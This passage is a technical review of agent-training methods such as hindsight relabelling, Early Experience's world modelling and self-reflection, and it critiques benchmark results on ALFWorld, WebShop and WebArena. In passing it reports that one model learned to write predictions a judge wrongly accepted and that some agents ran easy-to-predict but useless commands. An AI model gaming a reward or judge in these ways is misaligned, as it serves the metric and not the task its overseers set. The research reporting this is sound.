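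AgentHER's new instruction is to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it with scores of 0.86 and 0.91 because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues. But the agent's final answer mentions only 8 and doesn't list them, so a model trained on this trace learns to give a wrong answer after opening the right page.

### Valid examples don't guarantee a good policy

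In a proposition called "unbiasedness under a perfect judge", Ding states that if the judge never makes a mistake, every accepted pair of an instruction and a trace lies in the *support* of the ideal policy, meaning that the ideal policy could have produced it. This nearly restates the assumption that every accepted example is valid. It doesn't show that the examples occur in the right proportions, which is what "unbiased" would normally mean.

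It also doesn't show that copying valid examples produces a good policy. In Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis of the two-action agent, every attempt that reached goal A by accident was a valid demonstration of reaching A, and a perfect judge would have accepted it. Yet copying these attempts lowered the agent's success rate from 90% to 82%. A valid trace can also be full of detours, and an ideal policy would probably never produce such a trace.

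Ding extends the argument to imperfect judges. If a valid example brings an average gain of Δ, an invalid one does at most ε harm, and a share p of the examples is valid, the expected gain is at least pΔ − (1 − p)ε. With p at 97.1%, this is positive if ε is less than about 33Δ. But the calculation assumes that valid examples help, which is the point in question. Ding presents it as a plausibility argument, not a guarantee.

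*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of detours with *hindsight supervised learning*. A language model relabels the agent's runs, including successful ones, with every goal the agent achieved along the way. The model also marks which actions were relevant to each goal, and training leaves the others out of the loss. Training gives more weight to long tasks that the agent solved with few wasted actions.

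Their bound on the gap between the trained policy and an expert includes two terms that Ding's proposition lacks. One grows if the relabelled traces rarely cover situations that the expert would encounter. The other is 2(T − 1)δ, where T is the number of steps and δ is the average difference between the action probabilities in the relabelled traces and the expert's. Copying the traces more accurately doesn't reduce δ. On a 40-step task, a δ of only 1% adds 0.78 to the bound, although the gap itself can't exceed 1. The bound is a weak guarantee, but it identifies detours as a source of error separate from wrong labels.

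Li and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With 800 expert demonstrations, the model solved 55.2% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Adding relabelled traces raised this to 83.6%, but only to 58.2% when the model was also trained to copy the irrelevant actions. Relabelling only failed runs, and only with the last goal achieved, gave 67.9%. In a manual check, 180 of 200 labels were correct, a lower rate than Ding's. The large gain despite this suggests that removing irrelevant actions can matter more than removing the last few wrong labels.

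These results are also better evidence that an agent can learn from its own runs, because the model collects new traces throughout training. A much larger Llama model did the relabelling, but it solved only 20.9% of the same tasks when it acted itself, so the small model can't simply have learned its skill from the larger one. The method still requires expert demonstrations and a list of possible types of goal. It helped much less on a simulated shopping site, where each run can achieve only one goal.

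### Changing the trace as well

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the language model rewrite the steps. Its method, ECHO, doesn't require the agent to have achieved the new goal. In one example, the agent fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star on the way, and GPT-4o writes a short plan for reaching the star. The agent keeps such plans in its prompt for later tasks and replaces a plan when it finds a shorter one for the same goal. The model's weights don't change.

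Rewritten plans may include steps that don't work, so Hu and colleagues gave 40 of the plans back to the agent. It reached the goal in 34 cases. Two failures came from impossible steps, and four from the agent not following the plan. In this simple world of rooms and objects, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory. When the agent had to gather information from simulated colleagues, ECHO was slightly less accurate than Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes general notes on its mistakes.

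Ding also turned ECHO's rewritten traces into training data. After training on them, Qwen2.5-7B solved 21.6% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 26.5% for AgentHER. This doesn't settle which approach is better, because Hu and colleagues designed ECHO for memory, not fine-tuning.

A developer can check a new instruction more directly by running the agent on it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have a language model summarise a failed run and write a task that fits what the agent did. The agent then attempts this task from scratch, and a grader checks the result. About half of the failures lead to a successful run this way. BREW stores lessons from both successful and failed runs in written guides that the agent can consult.

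Relabelling raised one agent's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 56.8% to 61.7%. On a spreadsheet benchmark, success rose from 46.8% to 48.5%. Relabelling also increased the number of language model calls needed to build the collection by about 40%. Rerunning the agent on the new request could have fixed the example with the open issues, because the agent would have written its final answer to that request. But rerunning requires access to the environment and a way to grade a newly invented task, while AgentHER can relabel stored traces even if the website has since changed.

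## Early Experience, part one: predicting what an action leads to

AgentHER and the other relabelling methods keep the agent's actions and change the instruction. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, leaves the instruction unchanged. Its *implicit world modelling* method trains the agent to predict the environment's response to an action. The paper also introduces self-reflection, which starts from the same kind of data but trains the agent on explanations of why an expert's action was better.

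### Trying other actions where the expert acted

Data collection begins with expert demonstrations. At each state $s_i$ that the expert visited, the agent proposes K alternative actions $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^K$, executes each one and records the state $s_i^j$ that follows. This produces the dataset

$$D_{\text{rollout}} = \{(s_i, a_i^j, s_i^j)\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use the example of booking a flight. Suppose the expert types 30 April into an empty date field. With K set to 3, the agent starts from the empty field three times. It types 31 April, and the site displays an invalid date error. It presses the search button, and the site displays a prompt for a departure date. It clicks on the field, and a calendar opens. Each attempt adds a state, an action and a result to the dataset, without anyone having to rate the action.

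The procedure needs no reward, but it needs expert demonstrations because they determine which states the agent explores. Some of them had already passed a check for success. For WebArena, Zhang and colleagues took 554 successful attempts from leading agents on the public leaderboard. For Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, they kept only attempts that had earned a reward of 1.

The developer must also be able to return the environment to the same state several times. A text simulation can be restarted and the expert's actions replayed up to the chosen point. A live airline site is harder to reset because the session may expire, fares may change, and one of the alternative actions may buy a ticket.

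The method for choosing alternatives to the expert's action varied by environment. For ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the researchers randomly drew eight permitted actions per state. With the expert's own actions included, 21,031 expert steps yielded 189,279 examples. On WebArena, which has many more possible actions, the model wrote five alternatives per state. TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, had only 45 demonstrations, so the researchers executed every valid action at each state and collected over 70,000 examples.

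### Prediction first, then cloning

Implicit world modelling minimises

$$L_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

Since the states are text, this is the usual training objective of a language model. The model is given the current page and the action, then predicts the next page word by word. The policy uses the same parameters θ. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes acting and predicting as two conditional prediction problems that one network can learn from the same traces. The world model is "implicit" because there is no separate simulator, and the finished agent doesn't have to predict the next page before it acts.

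Training has two stages. The model first makes one pass through the prediction examples, including those with the expert's actions. It then trains on the expert's actions with the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. In the flight example, the first stage teaches the model that typing 31 April leads to an error message. This stage doesn't directly make the model less likely to type 31 April, because the loss covers only the words of the next page. The second stage raises the probability of typing 30 April.

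The cloning stage matters because training on next-state prediction alone can make an agent worse. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only to predict the next state word for word, using the model's own traces, and its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 13.0% to 2.8%.

Prediction also can't reveal a mistake that the environment doesn't show. In the hotel example, the site shows a thank-you page after the agent books the wrong date, and a model can correctly predict that page without learning that the date is wrong. It can learn that the site reads the month first only if some page displays "4 March".

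### Results on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared this training with plain imitation of the same demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, first with imitation and then with implicit world modelling. For SearchQA, it instead shows F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer matches the correct one.

| Benchmark | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
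| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 78.1 → 83.6 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 80.5 → 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 51.6 → 55.5 | 53.9 → 59.4 | 54.7 → 57.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 19.4 → 28.3 | 16.7 → 22.2 | 17.2 → 25.0 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 21.3 → 25.3 | 26.7 → 29.3 | 16.0 → 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 24.3 → 26.1 | 33.9 → 38.7 | 35.9 → 40.8 |
| SearchQA (research questions) | 38.0 → 39.0 | 39.9 → 40.8 | 41.0 → 44.3 |
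| WebShop (simulated online shop) | 41.8 → 60.2 | 51.6 → 56.2 | 47.3 → 58.6 |
| WebArena-Lite (self-hosted websites) | 6.1 → 8.5 | 4.2 → 7.3 | 4.9 → 8.5 |

All 24 scores improved, and the 3B model's gain of 18.4 points on WebShop was the largest. On WebArena-Lite, by contrast, the agents solved few of the 165 tasks. The 8B model's improvement from 4.9% to 8.5% means it solved 14 tasks instead of 8, which could easily be chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger across models, since the three together solved 40 tasks instead of 25, and two other models with over 70 billion parameters improved from 22 to 27 tasks and from 21 to 29.

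One comparison suggests that training on the outcomes of alternative actions helps more than training on the alternatives alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 8B model with direct preference optimisation, which made the expert's action more likely relative to the alternatives but didn't use their outcomes. This model reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 58.6% and 85.9% for implicit world modelling. However, the preference training collapsed within tens of steps, so its scores come from the best version before the collapse.

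The paper states that implicit world modelling used the same number of training updates as imitation, but this seems inconsistent with the ALFWorld data. At the stated batch size of 16, two passes through the expert's actions take about 2,600 updates, while one pass through the prediction examples takes about 11,800. Longer training may therefore explain part of the gain. Training longer on imitation alone might not have helped, though, because the researchers chose the length of that training partly by performance on validation tasks.

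Other researchers had less success with the method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports a rerun in which agents trained by imitation solved 82.5% of ALFWorld tasks and agents trained with implicit world modelling solved 83.1%. On τ²-Bench, a newer customer-service benchmark, the scores were 43.7% and 43.3%.

In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate only 32 traces after the prediction stage. It solved 3.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 12.0% for imitation alone. Prediction training probably made the model worse at producing actions, and 32 traces weren't enough to undo this. After reinforcement learning with a task reward, the model that had started with prediction solved slightly more tasks, 76.8% compared with 74.0%.

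The 8B model's success rate with implicit world modelling rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues increased K, the number of alternative actions tried in each state, but each extra alternative per state on ALFWorld requires executing another 21,031 actions. With an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld, the method outperformed imitation trained on all of them.

### Why prediction might improve actions

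Learning to predict an error message is useful only if it affects which commands the agent types. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might, using agents that work in a computer terminal. The terminal's output shows only part of the computer's state, so to predict the output of a test, the model has to keep track of which files its earlier commands created and which commands failed. It needs the same information to choose a sensible next command.

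The weights of trained models provide some support for this idea. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) compared the weight changes made by prediction training with those made by reward training. Both changes used similar input features but wrote to nearly orthogonal output directions. A model may therefore be able to use the same information about a page for predicting and acting without one skill overwriting the other.

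However, much of a typical page is irrelevant to the agent's decision. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists IDs, product names and random strings among the details a model can waste effort predicting.

Suppose the page that follows "31 April" contains 100 unchanged words, a six-word error message and a session code of eight random letters and digits. If the model gives each unchanged word a probability of 0.99, those words add about 1 to the loss. The error message adds about 4 if the model gives its first word a probability of 0.05 and the others 0.8. Each character of the code has 36 equally likely values, so the code adds 8 × log 36, or about 29, which is 85% of the total loss. The model can reduce this part only by memorising codes it will never see again.

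Zhang and colleagues avoided some of this noise by having a language model summarise the next state for WebShop, WebArena and SearchQA. On SearchQA, they found that predicting the retrieved documents directly worked less well, because many of the words had little to do with the search. The summaries for WebShop averaged 345 characters. WebShop's thank-you page displays a reward score, which could have let a reward into the training data. The published example summary mentions the score but not its value.

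### Scoring a prediction by its meaning

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* scores the whole prediction instead of copying the wording of the next state. The model reasons about an action and writes down the state it expects, $\hat{s}'$. A separate embedding model E turns this text and the true next state s′ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is

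$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}'), E(s')\big) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and τ is a fixed threshold. The reinforcement learning method GRPO then trains the model to earn this reward.

This stage uses reinforcement learning with a reward that measures only how accurate the prediction was. It uses no task reward or expert demonstrations. The model collects ordinary traces by attempting each training task several times, so the environment doesn't have to return to earlier states. This makes the method easier to use on a live website than Early Experience.

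The Qwen model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to 32.6%. A newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench, and its share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Adding reinforcement learning with a task reward raised the scores to 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

The training can be fragile. About 43% of the weaker Qwen model's recorded actions on ALFWorld were invalid, and its success rate was only 2.9% when the researchers didn't first remove most of the easy prediction examples. Replacing the embedding comparison with a judge model's yes-or-no verdict gave a success rate of 14.5%, partly because the model learned to produce predictions that the judge wrongly accepted. Comparing embeddings can also miss errors, since two confirmation pages that differ only in the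 date may well count as nearly identical.

### Choosing what to predict

The next page may also lack information the agent needs. Cai and colleagues therefore have the agent choose what each training target is about, in a method called *Agent-Authored World Modeling*. At each state, the agent writes three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search program finds relevant steps from other traces. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then uses these steps to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent trains to produce the resulting text from the state.

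On the hotel site, the agent might ask which date format the form accepts. If another trace contains a page that confirms the date as 4 March after the agent typed 03/04, the larger model can answer the question, which it could not do from the thank-you page in the agent's own attempt.

With the same 32 traces for cloning as before, this method raised the 1.5B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 12.0% to 24.7%, while implicit world modelling lowered it to 3.1%. These results don't involve a task reward during training, although the traces all came from successful attempts. Cai and colleagues' main results come after a further stage of reinforcement learning that does use one:

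| Training before reinforcement learning | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 74.0 | 84.6 | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| Implicit world modelling, then cloning | 76.8 | 86.7 | 67.2 | 73.2 |
| Agent-Authored World Modeling, then cloning | 83.1 | 90.1 | 73.4 | 76.6 |

Some of Agent-Authored World Modeling's advantage on ALFWorld may come from the larger model that wrote its targets, since implicit world modelling used the environment's raw text there. The WebShop comparison is fairer because the larger model wrote the targets for both methods.

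### Training prediction and action together

If a task reward is available, a developer can train prediction and action at the same time. Shrivastava and colleagues' method, which is unrelated to the ECHO that rewrites traces, adds the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{Env}}.$$

The first term trains the agent's commands with a reward of 1 if the final unit tests pass and 0 if they don't. The second is the usual word-by-word prediction loss on the terminal's output. The model already processes this output during reinforcement learning, so the second term needs no new attempts and very little computation. It also lets the model learn from failed attempts, which is valuable because often fewer than 15% of the 8B model's attempts succeeded.

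On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, the prediction term raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 2.70% to 5.17% and that of Qwen3-14B from 5.17% to 10.79%. With five attempts per task, the smaller model succeeded in 23 attempts instead of 12, and the larger one in 48 instead of 23. A model that had already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations improved by only one successful attempt, from 34 to 35. Shrivastava and colleagues also report that training on the prediction loss alone, without any test results, improved agents on unfamiliar tasks in some settings.

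Lu and colleagues' method, PaW, likewise combines GRPO and a task reward with next-state prediction, but it changes the prediction loss to reduce noise. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct word, the usual loss pushes up that word's logit with strength 1 − p. PaW instead uses 1 − p as the loss, which changes the strength to p(1 − p).

This lowers the push on a character of the random session code from 0.97 to 0.03. It also lowers the initial push on the first word of the error message, from 0.95 to about 0.05. But that word's probability can rise with training, which increases the push, while the random characters stay unpredictable. PaW leaves out words once their probability exceeds 0.2, and it gives prediction less weight on tasks where the agent already earns a high reward.

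With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning alone succeeded on 70.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 60.6% of WebShop tasks. PaW raised these rates to 77.9% and 68.6%, while adding the usual prediction loss lowered them to 68.5% and 57.2%. This drop seems to conflict with the results on terminal tasks, where the usual loss worked well. The weighting probably explains much of the difference. PaW's weight can be as high as 1, while Shrivastava and colleagues set λ to 0.05 and found that performance stalled or declined at 0.1. At 0.2, some of their agents ended up running commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

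*Model What Matters* (2026) instead uses the agent's later responses to decide which parts of an observation the model should learn to predict. It also trains the model jointly on prediction and a task reward.

### Does the content of the prediction matter?

An agent may improve after prediction training for reasons that have little to do with understanding its environment. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with the embedding-based method. In one version, they replaced each true next state with a real observation from a different step, so the model learned to predict the wrong results. In another, a coin flip decided the reward. The table shows the results for a 7B Qwen model on ALFWorld, in percent:

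| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True next states | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched states | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

The model trained on mismatched states was much worse at prediction than the untrained model, yet it kept about 90% of the improvement in single-attempt success. The coin-flip model kept about 73%. All three kinds of training made the agent compare more candidate actions and repeat itself less. The share of steps without a successfully executed action fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%. When the prompt no longer listed the permitted actions, training on true next states gave the worst result, 9.0% compared with about 14% for each of the others.

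Lu and colleagues ran a similar control with a very different result. Shuffling the pairs of actions and observations reduced PaW's gain from 7.9 points to 2.2 on ALFWorld and from 8.0 points to 0.6 on WebShop. A likely reason is that their comparison model had already trained with a task reward, which would have taught it to avoid invalid actions and loops. Any further gain had to come from something else, such as knowing what actions lead to. Che and colleagues started from an untrained agent that still took invalid actions and got stuck in loops.

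*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* includes another control, which rewarded the model only for using the correct output format. This raised success on ALFWorld to 15.1%, about half the rate reached with the coin-flip reward. The two results may be compatible, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A coin flip keeps producing these differences, but a format reward stops producing them once every answer has the correct format, and training then stops.

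Che and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and a form of self-distillation, but not prediction followed by cloning. Early Experience's imitation baseline had already been trained on expert actions, so it probably had fewer basic problems than Che and colleagues' untrained agent. Repeating Early Experience's first stage with states that don't match the actions would show how much of the improvement depends on learning what each action does.

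## Early Experience, part two: explaining why the expert's action was better

An agent that has learned to predict the error message for 31 April must still work out that it should type something else because of the error. The Early Experience paper's other method, *self-reflection*, puts this reason into words and trains the agent to write it before acting.

### How an explanation becomes a training example

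As before, the agent proposes alternatives to the expert's action $a_i$ in each state $s_i$ of a demonstration, and the developer executes them and records the outcomes. The developer then gives the same language model the state, the expert's action, the alternatives and the outcome of each action, and prompts it to write an internal monologue that compares the actions and justifies the expert's choice.

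Zhang and colleagues give an example from WebShop, the simulated online shop. A user has $20 to spend on a shirt. The expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the agent's alternative is a $30 red shirt. The model writes that the red shirt has the preferred colour but exceeds the budget, while the blue shirt meets both the style requirement and the budget. In the training example, the input is the page, and the target is this explanation followed by the click on the blue shirt.

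If $c_i^j$ is the explanation of why the expert's action was better than alternative j, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term splits into two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(c, a \mid s) = \log p_\theta(c \mid s) + \log p_\theta(a \mid s, c).$$

Suppose the agent clicks on the blue shirt with a probability of 0.5 when it acts immediately, and 0.95 after writing about the budget. The click adds 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.69 in plain cloning. A 40-word explanation, with a typical probability of 0.6 per word, adds about 20. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the explanation, and the method depends on good explanations leading to good actions.

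The input contains neither the outcomes nor the list of alternatives, so the trained agent has to think of the budget itself. Zhang and colleagues hope it learns to check constraints in general, not just which shirt to click. They mix the explanations with ordinary expert examples during training.

### Where it helped most

Self-reflection beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. It did better than implicit world modelling in 13 of them, worse in 9 and equally well in 2.

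The largest gains came on TravelPlanner, where the agent fills in a multi-day itinerary. The 8B model's success rate on the 180 trips rose from 17.2% to 32.2%, and the 7B model also gained 15 points. For the 8B model, the share of plans that met every commonsense constraint, such as varying the restaurants, rose from 25.0% to 42.2%. The share that met all the user's constraints, such as the budget, rose only from 46.7% to 51.1%.

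On ScienceWorld, the 8B model improved from 54.7% to 68.0%, but the two smaller models gained less than 5 points. The smallest gains were on SearchQA, where the 3B model went from 38.0 to 38.6 and the 8B model from 41.0 to 41.8. On WebArena-Lite, the 3B model went from 6.1% to 7.3%, a difference of two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when an agent's mistakes come from faulty reasoning over many steps, and prediction helps most when the environment responds consistently. This fits TravelPlanner well but WebShop less well. They describe WebShop as predictable, yet the 7B model scored 62.2% there with self-reflection and only 56.2% with implicit world modelling.

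Unlike implicit world modelling, self-reflection didn't keep improving with more alternatives per state and worked best with two to four. One reason is that a longer list is more likely to include an action as good as the expert's. If each alternative has a 10% chance of being as good, at least one will be in 27% of states with three alternatives, 57% with eight and 96% with thirty. The models also have difficulty comparing many outcomes at once. But the limit may depend on the environment, because Early Experience explored up to 30 alternatives per state on TravelPlanner, where the gains were largest.

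### What the controls rule out

An agent trained this way writes more before it acts, which might help regardless of what it writes. Zhang and colleagues tested this and other explanations with the 8B model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning forced at test time | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| Explanations written without alternatives or outcomes | 25.0 | 74.2 |
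| Preference training on expert and alternative actions | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

The third row adapts STaR. The model explains the expert's action without access to alternative actions or their outcomes, and training on these explanations works worse than training on the actions alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the explanations contain invented facts. The result shows that plausible reasoning before an action is not always enough to improve training.

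The comparison with STaR-style explanations doesn't show that the outcomes cause the benefit, because those explanations lacked both the outcomes and the alternative actions. The benefit could come from comparing actions, even without seeing their results. Keeping the alternatives but hiding their outcomes would separate the two effects, as would replacing the outcomes with ones from other steps, as Che and colleagues did in their test of prediction.

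Some of the human demonstrations in WebShop were inefficient, so the researchers wrote explanations only for those with fewer than 15 steps, which yielded 6,235 explanations from a dataset of 15,464 expert steps. Self-reflection therefore gave extra weight to the more efficient demonstrations, and that alone may have improved its results in the comparison.

The evidence against preference training is weaker. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 128 test tasks, which would mean self-reflection solved only three more tasks than preference training and six more than imitation. Preference training may also have collapsed early because of its settings. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used it on similar pairs as a first stage before imitation and reinforcement learning. The final WebShop score was 41.4% with that stage and 39.5% without it, but the ALFWorld score was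 slightly lower with it.

Self-reflection may also have had more training. Zhang and colleagues report the same number of steps for every method, but they also report the same number of passes through the data. Equal passes would mean more training for self-reflection, because adding explanations enlarges the dataset, nearly doubling it on Tau-Bench. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of imitation training for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on ALFWorld fell slightly, from 85.7% to 84.8%, but success on WebShop rose from 28.0% to 31.4%. Longer training could account for some of the gains, but probably not all of them.

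### Unfamiliar tasks, fewer demonstrations and larger models

Zhang and colleagues ran several further tests on both Early Experience methods. The first used tasks that differed from the training tasks. Each cell gives the score for imitation, implicit world modelling and self-reflection, in that order:

| Benchmark | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 74.2 / 77.3 / 77.3 | 64.1 / 70.3 / 71.1 | 63.3 / 78.1 / 72.7 |
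| BFCLv3 | 5.3 / 8.9 / 13.8 | 7.6 / 12.9 / 8.3 | 6.7 / 7.6 / 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 40.5 / 45.4 / 44.0 | 47.0 / 49.5 / 51.2 | 47.4 / 49.6 / 50.7 |

Both methods beat imitation everywhere, and the 8B model's gains on ALFWorld were much larger than on familiar tasks. One would expect this if trying other actions prepares an agent for states the expert never reached.

The BFCLv3 averages combine three kinds of difficulty. The 8B model with self-reflection improved from 8.0% to 17.3% on tasks with a lot of irrelevant data. Its score fell from 10.7% to 6.7% on tasks where the user left out a necessary detail and the agent should have asked for it. That drop is only about three tasks, but an agent would plausibly have trouble with such requests if its training explanations all end by justifying the expert's next action.

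Like implicit world modelling, self-reflection needs fewer demonstrations than imitation. It beat imitation trained on the full set while using only an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop (about 200 of 1,571) and half of them on ALFWorld.

With models of more than 70 billion parameters, the gains on WebArena-Lite were small. Self-reflection raised the number of solved tasks from 22 to 25 out of 165 for a Llama model and from 21 to 26 for a Qwen model, slightly less than implicit world modelling did. There is no sign in these results that the benefit disappears with scale, but the differences are too small to show much more.

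### Starting reinforcement learning from each model

If a task reward becomes available later, a developer can continue with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues applied GRPO with the same settings to each trained model. The table shows the 8B model's scores before and after this stage. The SearchQA scores are averages over four question sets.

| Starting point | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
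|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 25.0 → 83.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 32.1 → 38.4 |
| Imitation | 80.5 → 93.8 | 47.3 → 80.5 | 45.4 → 47.1 |
| Implicit world modelling | 85.9 → 97.7 | 58.6 → 91.4 | 48.0 → 49.8 |
| Self-reflection | 85.2 → 98.5 | 58.2 → 89.8 | 48.0 → 51.0 |

On WebShop, the untrained model almost never succeeded, so it had hardly any successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the imitation-trained model, but it still performed worse than the Early Experience models.

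Zhang and colleagues write that this advantage sometimes narrows but never reverses. That is true of the averages, but not of MuSiQue, the question set that supplied the training tasks. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 47.7 on MuSiQue when it had started from imitation, 45.9 from implicit world modelling and 46.5 from self-reflection. In their conference abstract, they more cautiously call the results "promising signals".

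*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested implicit world modelling before GRPO, but without expert demonstrations. The combination beat GRPO alone in only three of eight pairings of model and benchmark. On WebShop, it lowered a 7B Qwen model's success rate from 67.5% to 61.6%. Prediction training may therefore need the cloning stage to provide a good starting point for GRPO.

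### Reasons invented after the fact

The prompt for self-reflection presents the expert's choice as correct, but sometimes that choice is no better than the alternative. In one of the paper's ALFWorld examples, the agent has to put two books on a bed. Three books lie on a desk, and the expert takes book 3. If the agent had proposed taking book 1, the model would have had to make up a reason why book 3 was better, because none exists.

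Even the shirt example has this problem. The user apparently prefers red, and the model's explanation lists this as an advantage of the red shirt. It then justifies the blue shirt by its style and price without mentioning that the colour is wrong. Buying the blue shirt may still be the best choice, but an agent that learns from this explanation may also learn to ignore requirements that its chosen action doesn't meet.

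Early Experience discards explanations that support a different action from the expert's. On WebArena, 3,190 explanations remained from 7,044 expert steps. If the model wrote one explanation per step, more than half failed to support the expert's action, even though the model had been told which action the expert took. The filter removes the model's errors, but it also removes explanations that correctly identify another action as just as good.

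Liu and colleagues tested how well a model can identify the expert's action without help. They gave an untrained Qwen3-8B model 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, each with the expert's action and an alternative in random order. The model picked the expert's action 45% of the time, no better than chance. When they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the alternative, the model chose the alternative in 82% of cases, so a bad explanation can lead to a bad action.

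True explanations can also be a problem if they contain information the agent doesn't have yet. In a Tau-Bench example, a customer gives her name and postcode, and the expert looks up her account. The model's explanation mentions the account ID that the lookup returned. But during training this explanation comes before the lookup, so the agent learns to write down an ID it hasn't seen yet.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this mismatch for ordinary questions. They had a model write reasoning with the answer in view and trained Qwen3-8B on the result. Qwen3-8B's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%, probably in large part because the training data contained little advanced mathematics. But when the model writing the reasoning first wrote an abstract outline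 of the steps, the score fell only to 40.0%, so how it wrote the reasoning also mattered. Telling that model to hide the answer made its word choices depend on the answer even more.

A developer can instead test whether an explanation is useful. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, had a model write eight explanations for each expert decision, mostly in poker games. They scored each one by how much it raised the model's own probability of making that decision:

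$$\Delta = \log p_\theta(a \mid s, c) - \log p_\theta(a \mid s).$$

For the shirt, Δ would be log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64. An explanation that made no difference would score zero. Yang and colleagues kept at most the two best explanations for each decision, and their method lost its advantage when they chose explanations at random.

An explanation can easily pass this test by naming the action, as Zhang and colleagues' published examples often do in their last sentence. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model only a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as folding most of the time. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) proposes testing whether ideas written from known solutions help the model solve the problem. This test is stricter, but it requires a way to check the solution.

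### Reruns and alternatives from 2026

Liu and colleagues also reran self-reflection, with one alternative per state. They compared it with their own method, which shows the model the expert's action and an alternative in random order and rewards it for choosing the expert's. The model can use any reasoning it likes, so it doesn't have to copy an invented reason. The method uses reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from the demonstration and not from the outcome of the task. Ordinary imitation follows. The table shows success rates in percent, except for ScienceWorld, where it shows average scores out of 100:

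| Model and benchmark | Imitation | Self-reflection | Choosing, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 85.7 | 86.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 28.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 85.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ALFWorld | 62.6 | 42.6 | 74.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, WebShop | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ScienceWorld | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

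Most of the gains from self-reflection in the rerun are much smaller than in the original paper, and Olmo's score on ALFWorld fell by 20 points. Another method that trains on written deliberation lowered that score even further, to 36.9%, so Olmo may learn poorly from this kind of text in general. The rerun used different models and fewer alternatives, so it isn't an exact replication, but it makes a consistent benefit across models look less likely.

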